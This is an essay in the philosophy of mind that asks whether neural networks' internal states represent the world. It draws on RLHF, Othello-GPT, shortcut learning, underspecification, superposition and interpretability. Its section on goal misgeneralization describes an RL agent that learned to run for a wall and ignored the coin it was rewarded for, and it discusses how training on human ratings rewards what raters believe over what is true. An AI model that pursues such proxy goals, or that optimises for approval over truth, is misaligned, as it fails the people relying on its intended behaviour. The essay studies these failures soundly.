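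The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call token prediction the model's proximate function and distinguish it from ultimate functions, the broader goals that the model achieves by predicting tokens. Describing the world accurately could be one of these goals.

Their clearest case is preference fine-tuning. Developers have the model produce several answers to the same question, and human raters rank the answers by standards that often include truthfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train another model to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help produce true answers persist through this process *because* they carry information about the world. These states can keep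 the function of carrying that information even if the model still makes many mistakes.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that a teleosemanticist needs functions directed at particular things. A general reward for truth doesn't obviously give one state the function of carrying information about Paris and another the function of carrying information about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the adjustments are specific. When raters reward a true answer about Paris, training mostly strengthens whatever in the network contributed to that answer. But pretraining probably produced those states, so fine-tuning would have to give them a new function by preserving them for a new reason. Biologists accept that traits can gain functions this way, although it is hard to say how much preservation is enough.

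Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about the other route, which uses pretraining alone. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. A model that memorised every description would use its weights inefficiently, so training should favour states that track the situations described.

They support this with Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could tell from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that the model marks squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activity,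 its predictions changed to match the altered board. The model therefore uses this internal state, which Coelho Mollo and Millière take to have the function of carrying information about the board.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained to predict tokens can do more than record which token tends to follow which. It is weaker evidence that the content reaches beyond text, because in Othello the list of moves determines the position. A computer can generate legal games without a board or players, and a model trained on them could develop the same states. The arrangement of the pieces is then a complicated fact about the list, whereas no amount of text determines a mountain's height. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves note that games are unusually well defined, and they expect this route to work only in limited domains.

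Other researchers have found that language models arrange colours and places in ways that match real colours and geography. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match is not enough to give a state content about the world, but allows that a state could have such content if the match plays the right role.

### Rewards that depend on belief

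*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same kind of theory but argues that language models have trouble meeting the selection requirement. On its account, the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of outputs.

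Some invented numbers show why the raters matter. Suppose they judge 100 answers and reward exactly those that they believe.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Raters believe the answer and reward it | 88 | 4 |
| Raters disbelieve the answer and do not reward it | 3 | 5 |

The model was rewarded for every answer the raters believed and for no others, whereas reward matched truth in only 93 of the 100 cases. The four false answers in the top row are a particular problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Millikan could leave a frog's snaps at debris out of the explanation, but these four answers affected the weights in the same way as the 88 true ones. The feature common to all 92 successes is that the raters believed what the model wrote.

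Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters believed most of these answers because they were true, perhaps after looking them up. That would explain why true answers were usually rewarded, but only through the raters' beliefs. The theory would still have to explain why the content concerns truth, the more distant cause of the reward, rather than what the raters believed.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system need not represent the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned. This makes its conclusion easier to accept. If most human beliefs about mountains are true, a model that represents those beliefs will usually give a mountain's height correctly.

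### Cojocariu's objection to the method

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training involves genuine selection but asks, "selection against what?" A frog whose detector fires at nothing goes hungry, so the world it represents also selects it. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing suitable language. Raters do apply standards of factual accuracy, but the connection with the world is theirs, and the model has it only through them. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when applied to such systems.

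A related complaint is that a state can have causes in the world without responding to the world. If we remove the fly, the frog's detector stops firing. A model trained on text about fire has fires among the remote causes of its weights, but its states vary with the text. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take such a model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, since going outside without protection would kill them, but the model still recommends a walk outside for fresh air.

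The Mars example shows less than it seems to. On Millikan's theory, the signal of Dretske's southern bacteria is false in the North Atlantic but still has content. Likewise, the model's advice could be about the world, and false on Mars because the world has changed. The example also considers only what the model learned in training, but if a user types that it is raining now, the model's activity depends on the rain through the user's sentence.

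Cojocariu's point about borrowed standards is stronger, and it resembles Fodor's objection to relying on a teacher's intentions. A theory that relies on raters' beliefs cannot explain how anything came to have content in the first place. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need it to, because they distinguish *how* a model's states came to have content from *whether* they have it independently of anyone's interpretation. They accept that the states came to have content through people whose thoughts already had it. This is a fair reply, provided that some other theory explains how people's thoughts have content. It leaves open whether the model acquires content about the world or only about what its raters think.

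### Text in the place of reflected light

Much of this dispute is about horizontal indeterminacy. A mountain causes surveyors to form beliefs, they write text, and the text causes a state of the model. Text plays the role that light plays between the fly and the frog, since the mountain affects the model only through text.

Millikan's theory excludes light as the content of the frog's signal because the frog has no use for the light once the signal has occurred. The same reasoning does not exclude text as the content of word vectors, because the pretraining loss compares the model's prediction with the next piece of text. Text is both the model's input and the standard for its success, as light would be for a frog that could live on it. A consumer-based theory therefore gives the frog's signal a distant content and word vectors a nearby one.

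The theory can still give different results for other kinds of training. If raters decide what counts as success, the theory favours their beliefs. If the training program runs the model's code to check whether it works, success depends on what the code does, not on anyone's approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss robots whose training ties their inner states to successful movements. A robot's hand closes on a cup only if the cup is there, and the camera image does nothing more once the arm has its instructions. Millikan's argument about the frog applies here almost unchanged. Shea's theory similarly makes content depend on training, since it starts from the task.

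Neander's theory is harder to apply. She excludes light from the content of the toad's representation because the toad responds to light only as a means of responding to worms. A language model responds to the mountain by responding to text, which suggests that the content is about the mountain. But Goldstein and Levinstein defend world-directed content by arguing that representing the world is an efficient means of predicting text, which makes text the end and the world the means. The toad case had no such conflict. Neander's condition concerns what selection favoured a system for, so the second description seems closer to what she had in mind, and in pretraining it counts against content about the world.

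Dretske and Schulte appealed instead to the many different stimuli that can lead to one state. A model might enter the same state on reading "Paris is the capital of France", "the French capital, Paris" or a Spanish sentence with the same meaning. The state probably does not represent any particular wording, since none is present every time. This argument is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about efficient prediction, and it works well for ruling out particular wordings. But the writers' belief that Paris is the capital is also a common cause of these sentences, and it is nearer to the model in the causal chain than the city is. Under Schulte's rule that the nearer of two equally natural causes is the content, the state would therefore represent the belief. The sentences themselves may also share a statistical pattern, like the brightest region in Balthazar's example.

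Comparing models with each other doesn't settle what their states represent either. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as models improve, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar or different, even when some work with images and others with text. They suggested that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that such measurements cannot show why a state has one content and not another. A common cause in the world might well explain why the models converge, but the fly is also a common cause of the light and the pattern on the frog's retina, and philosophers still disagree about whether the frog represents the fly, the light or the pattern.

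One could say, as Bergman does of the frog, that a model's state has all the contents the theory allows. Coelho Mollo and Millière are somewhat sympathetic to this view, since they think traditional worries about determinate content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. But they and their critics disagree about whether content extends beyond text and belief. If a state has all these contents, they are right that it represents the world, but it also represents co-occurrence statistics and human beliefs.

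Even if a language model represents the world, people might not recognise what it represents. Looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly "alien", because the models' training and standards of success differ so much from ours. A model could track something real that helps it to predict text or earn rewards, but that no human word picks out. Vertical indeterminacy would then involve candidate contents that we could not list.

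## Whether training makes the problem milder or harsher than evolution does

Even when people can name every candidate content, training may leave several of them tied. A model with two weights is small enough to show why. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and its loss is the squared difference between y and a target. Suppose that the two inputs are equal in every training case and that the target is always x₁. Training starts with both weights at 0 and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the loss, a method called gradient descent.

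1. Each weight changes in proportion to the current error multiplied by that weight's own input.
2. The inputs are equal, so the weights grow at the same rate and stay equal.
3. The error disappears when w₁ + w₂ = 1, so training ends with both weights at 0.5.

If the second input is instead always twice the first, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so w₁ ends at 0.2 and w₂ at 0.4.

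Both models fit their training data perfectly, but given x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 0.5 and the second 0.2. Weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted either set of data just as well, and would have given 1. The scale of the inputs and the starting weights therefore explain why training ended where it did, and the loss does not. If the first model had started at 0.8 and 0, it would have ended at 0.9 and 0.1. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a general version of this result, which is that gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data exactly.

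The first model's target was always equal to both x₁ and x₂, and we chose to call it x₁. That choice is no reason to say that the model's output represents x₁ rather than x₂.

One extra training case can break the tie. If it has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 1, only weights of 1 and 0 fit all the data. Training still has to run long enough for this case to bring the weights close to those values. Suppose it is one case in 100, and both inputs are 1 in the other 99. The weights quickly get close to 0.5 each, which brings the average squared error down to 0.0025. From there they move toward 1 and 0 about 400 times more slowly.

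### Shortcuts in image classifiers

In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its coat nearly always go together. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, but 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched the texture. When the experimenters trained a ResNet-50 on photographs whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, 81% of such answers matched the shape.

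Two years later, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described many such cases as shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fail in other conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have separated the two classes. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

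They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Animals take shortcuts too, such as some rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour but were smelling the paint.

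Recent work has changed our understanding of which shortcuts networks take. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small pieces of the image, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so the weakness depends heavily on how the network is trained.

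Burgert and colleagues also found that the "texture" in the 2018 images included colour and fragments of local shape, and that it filled the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already found that the preference for texture increased with the amount of textured background. Several properties therefore occurred together in the 2018 test images, as they do in many training sets, so the networks' answers could not show which one mattered. The two sets of results are still compatible, because a network can classify by texture when cues conflict and still classify well without it when they don't.

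The shortcut also varies with the kind of image. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which texture should matter. Networks relied instead on low-frequency patterns, or gradual changes across the image. Removing these patterns from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on familiar kinds of data and up to 40% on unfamiliar ones. Timing may also matter, since *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) links the rule a network learns to how reliable a cue was early in training.

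### Fifty networks with nearly the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
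|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since the networks were usually wrong about ObjectNet images and each image has many possible wrong answers.

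Such a training process is *underspecified*, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the data favour a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of the lesions learned to rely on the ink. The most accurate rule for those photographs includes the ink, so the data favoured the shortcut, whereas the 50 ResNets did equally well.

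Language models varied in the same way. The experimenters trained 100 versions of one model to judge how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. They measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender followed the proportion of women employed in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), one experimenter's look back at this work, concludes that arbitrary and even random choices often determine such properties. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two copies of one medical imaging model can differ significantly, researchers need stronger evidence before they call a different model better.

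These results are awkward for a theory that derives content from the loss and the training data alone, because it would have to assign the same contents to all 50 ResNets even though they respond differently to pixelated images. This difficulty hardly arises for frogs of one species, because they inherit much the same visual system. Separate training runs are more like separate lineages that evolved in identical environments.

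### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

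Such an agent still gets many coins by bumping into them. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network's critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. So a reward that depended only on the coin had produced an action-choosing part that tracked a direction and a critic that tracked a wall.

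Theories of content differ about this agent much as they do about the frog. On a theory like Millikan's, the state that sends the agent right means that the coin is to the right, because going right succeeded in training only when the coin was there. The state is therefore false when the coin is elsewhere. On a theory like Neander's, the state represents whatever the network has the function of responding to. The tests suggest that this is not the coin, so the state may be correct even when the coin is elsewhere. Saying that the agent pursues the wrong goal, as the paper's title does, favours something like the second reading. On the first, the agent has the right goal but is mistaken about where the coin is, which sounds odd because the agent runs past a coin in plain view.

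When the experimenters broke the coincidence by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Training does not always separate the real goal from a stand-in so easily. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. For ordinary training to teach the real goal rather than the stand-in, the two had to differ in about 10% of levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. They also proved that if such levels are rare enough, always heading for the corner earns very nearly the best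 possible average reward. Training that stops when reward is very nearly optimal can therefore settle on that strategy, like the two-weight model stuck close to 0.5 and 0.5. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general result of this kind for goals that a training environment does not distinguish.

The 2025 remedy was to search for informative levels instead of waiting for them to appear. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns on a level than the best strategy would. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that picks high-regret levels shows it more levels of that kind. The most advanced version, which used each level's best possible score, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. Less advanced versions sometimes failed, and a program that can only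 replay existing levels cannot help if none of them separates the two goals.

### What experimenters can do with a network

There is a strong case that training makes the disjunction problem milder than evolution does, because researchers can inspect training and rerun it under different conditions. Nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs in a pond where flies are red, so philosophers have to imagine such cases. People who train a network can keep the data and the loss, count how often two properties occur together, and add cases where only one of them occurs. They can also repeat the training with 50 seeds, and change a state inside the finished network to see what happens next.

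Much of the advantage, however, is that training history is easier to learn about, and content indeterminacy does not come from missing information. Someone who had watched every meal that any frog ever ate could still wonder whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food". The two-weight model's complete training record fits on a page, and it shows that the two inputs contributed equally.

Adding a case that breaks the tie informs us and also produces a different model. The new model, with weights of 1 and 0, responds to x₁ but not x₂, and it reached its target because of x₁. Theories that start from what a state responds to now agree with theories that start from what made it useful.

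Training can decide between two candidate contents only if the network can detect the difference between them. Suppose that half the coins in CoinRun were counterfeits that looked exactly like the others but earned no reward. No number of training levels would teach the agent to avoid them. The choice between "coin" and "genuine coin" would then be like the choice between "fly" and "wholesome fly" for the frog. Training can settle whether the agent goes for coins or walls, but it doesn't answer the philosophers' original question about the frog.

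The loss does remove one difficulty. Neander's antelope gene spread because of a whole series of benefits, and it was unclear which one was its function. In training, the program calculates a single number, and later benefits do not affect the weights. (People also decide which trained networks to keep, but that is a separate round of selection.)

### Artificial coincidences and missing needs

Flies stay both dark and nourishing because flies produce more flies. The stars, by contrast, were at the top right of the picture because the experimenters' program put them there, and the link between shape and location lasted only as long as people used that program. The token on the X-rays correlated with pneumonia because of where patients happened to go and how someone assembled the data. Frogs that relied on such an accidental correlation would probably have starved within a few generations.

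Martínez's theory, which bases content on the mechanism that keeps properties together, has trouble with the network that sorts stars from moons. In this case, the mechanism was a piece of software, so the theory would imply that the network represents either a category that exists only in one data set or nothing at all.

Training differs from evolution only in degree, because evolution also produces stand-in goals. Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. The researchers expect learners to acquire goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent reward, and complex environments contain many such goals.

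The other complaint is that a network has no needs. A toad that eats cardboard gets thinner whatever anyone thinks, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patient, not the network. The loss compares the network's output only with a label. If a radiologist mislabelled 5 scans in 100, a network that reproduced those mistakes would have a lower loss than one that detected pneumonia perfectly. "Pneumonia" and "what the radiologist would call pneumonia" are rival contents, and the loss favours the second, just as training on human approval favours what raters believe over what is true.

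The network still has functions, because reducing the loss can explain why parts of it persisted. But it has no need that would make its content the disease rather than the label, as hunger makes the content food rather than the fly's appearance.

### Several features in one unit

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one unit has to carry two features, a and b, which are never negative and are each present in one input out of 100. The unit could take the value a − b. A later layer that keeps only positive values recovers a, and one that reverses the sign first recovers b. If both features are present with equal strength, they cancel and the later layers miss them, but if they are independent this can happen in only about one input in 10,000. Without the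 step that discards negative values, a readout would leave at least half the variation in each feature unexplained.

Superposition can produce units that respond to several unrelated things, which looks like Fodor's disjunction problem. Teleosemantics can treat a frog's response to pellets as an error because pellets never fed frogs. But a and b both helped to reduce the loss, so the history of selection gives no reason to exclude either. A theory based on how later layers use the unit handles this example fairly well, since those layers respond differently to its positive and negative values.

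In larger networks the sharing involves many units at once. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, takes the representations in a deep network to be patterns of activity across a layer rather than the activity of single units. That seems right, but it leaves open how to divide that activity into representations. Researchers often divide it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each pattern of activity from a few of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss feature splitting, in which the method yields a few coarse features or many fine ones depending on the experimenters' settings. There is no principled way to say which list is correct. They doubt that there has to be a single correct list and suggest choosing one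 to suit the purpose at hand.

If they are right, part of the indeterminacy comes earlier than in the frog's case. Philosophers could argue about what the frog's signal means because they had already agreed on which state was the signal. But the difference is partly due to their simple example. Ewert came to think that several types of cell work together to control each of a toad's movements.

### What feature labels can settle

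Interpretability researchers often label a unit or direction "whiskers" or "Golden Gate Bridge", for example. Williams and colleagues complain that the word "feature" sometimes means the direction inside the network and sometimes the property of the input, which confuses a vehicle with its content. Researchers also need to justify the label. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) held that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers. Their view is close to the theory that Fodor's disjunction problem was meant to refute. If every whiskered animal in the data is a cat, the unit correlates just as well with cats' faces.

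Recent results give further reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature's being present in a layer to its explaining what the network computes. They point out that a label may predict very well when a direction is active even if the network does not use that direction. They also report a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and any property a researcher might look for. When the researchers who proved this corrected for it, many of the similarities between models that others had reported disappeared.

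Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to identify what units represent without looking at inputs. The test networks recognised handwritten digits and had one output unit for each digit. After shuffling the output units, Lässig compared the relations among their weights with those in networks whose units were already identified. This matched every unit to its digit in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but only 38% of units in networks trained without it. Both kinds of network were about equally good at recognising digits, so networks can perform equally well with very different internal organisation. The method can identify which unit is for sevens, but not whether that unit means "seven" or "a stroke of this shape", because it takes its labels from the reference networks.

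What a state responds to, what it causes and what training selected it for are separate questions. Suppose a state in the pneumonia network occurs whenever the hospital's token is on the scan, and 80 of the 100 training patients whose scans had the token had pneumonia. An experimenter can paste the token onto a healthy patient's scan. If the state occurs, it responds to the token. The experimenter can also switch the state on without changing the scan. If the diagnosis changes to pneumonia, the state causes that diagnosis. Training connected the state to the diagnosis because most of the patients with the token had pneumonia, but neither experiment shows this. A theory like Neander's would assign the state the content "token", based on the first result, while a theory like Millikan's would assign it "pneumonia", or perhaps "labelled as pneumonia", based on what made the connection useful.

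Retraining the network on scans without tokens would not directly test what training selected the state for, because it would produce another network with another history, like the frogs that evolved among red triangular flies in the argument Artiga criticised. Sober's test keeps the mechanism as it is, which we can do with a network by stopping the training partway and changing only the next batch of scans. If the patients whose scans had the token were healthy, the next adjustment would weaken the connection between the state and the diagnosis. If the patients had pneumonia but their scans had no token, the state would not occur and the connection would not strengthen. The connection strengthened only because the scans had the token and the patients had pneumonia, so both properties were causes, just as the prey's look and its food value both were for the frog.
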